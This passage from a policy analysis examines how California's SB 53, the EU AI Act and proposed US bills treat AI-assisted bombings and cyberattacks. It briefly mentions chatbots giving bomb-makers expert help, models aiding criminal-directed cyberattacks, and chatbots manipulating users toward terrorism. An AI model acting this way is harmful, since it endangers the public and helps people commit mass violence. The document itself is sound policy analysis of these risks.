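| Help with ordinary explosives | Not a named risk | Outside the definition | Outside the definition |
| Major cyberattacks | A named risk | Covered if AI acts without meaningful human oversight | Covered on similar terms |

The 1995 Oklahoma City truck bomb killed 168 people, well above SB 53's threshold of 50 deaths or serious injuries. But SB 53 counts a model's help with a weapon only if the weapon is chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear. A chatbot's expert help with a similar truck bomb would therefore not count, however many people the bomb killed.

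The AI Act is more flexible, because its Code of Practice tells developers to look for systemic risks beyond the four it names. A developer could therefore include ordinary explosives, though it probably doesn't have to, since the Act defines systemic risks in terms of large-scale effects. But if a model contributed to a fatal bombing, the developer might have to report it as a serious incident.

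The laws cover cyberattacks better, though not perfectly. The Code of Practice covers models that make large-scale attacks much easier, even if a criminal directs the attack. SB 53 covers a cyberattack only if the AI acts without meaningful human oversight and a single incident causes more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage. In most of the attacks Anthropic has reported, people chose the targets and reviewed the results. An attack run this way could fall outside SB 53 even if it caused more than $1 billion in damage, because a criminal was supervising the AI.

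This wording suits loss of control better than misuse. California could fix it by covering any major cyberattack to which a model materially contributed, whether or not a person supervised the model. Lawmakers could also add conventional explosives to the list of weapons. That would cover a bombing on the scale of Oklahoma City but not smaller ones, which rarely injure more than 50 people. For smaller bombings, requiring tests of how often a chatbot gives bomb-makers useful help would do more than lowering the casualty threshold.

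The EU's AI Act bans manipulative AI, which the European Commission says includes chatbots that manipulate users into terrorism. Under the Digital Services Act, a company that hosts users' content has to alert the authorities promptly if it learns of a suspected crime that threatens someone's life. If that duty covers chatbot companies, they can't wait for proof that an attack is imminent, which is what OpenAI did before the Tumbler Ridge shooting. But lawmakers wrote the rule with websites and social media in mind, and it is less clear how it applies to private conversations with a chatbot.

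### Proposals in the US Congress

The US House of Representatives has passed a bill, sponsored by Texas Republican August Pfluger, that would require the Department of Homeland Security to assess each year how terrorist organisations use generative AI. *Pfluger's Generative AI Terrorism Risk Assessment Act Passes the U.S. House*, from his office, gives ISIS and al-Qaeda as examples of these organisations.

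The House approved the Generative AI Terrorism Risk Assessment Act by voice vote on 19 November 2025, and the Senate sent it to a committee the next day. LegiScan's *Generative AI Terrorism Risk Assessment Act* (2025) listed no further action as of early September 2026. A related Senate bill went to the same committee on 11 June 2026, according to LegiScan's *Generative AI Terrorism Risk Assessment Act* (2026). Both bills will expire if Congress doesn't pass them before its term ends on 3 January 2027.

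Yearly assessments could bring together evidence that police forces, intelligence agencies and AI companies now hold separately, though they wouldn't stop an attack directly. They would need to cover people acting alone to be most useful, since the bombers in Las Vegas and Palm Springs did not belong to organisations like ISIS or al-Qaeda.

Senator Hassan has called for faster action. Lichtenberg reports that after GAO published the results of its covert test in November 2026, she said a major AI-assisted attack was "a question of when—not if" unless Congress acted. She plans to hold at least one hearing on AI safety early in 2027. GAO made no recommendations, so Congress will have to decide for itself whether to require better safeguards from AI companies, tighter controls on explosives precursors, or both.
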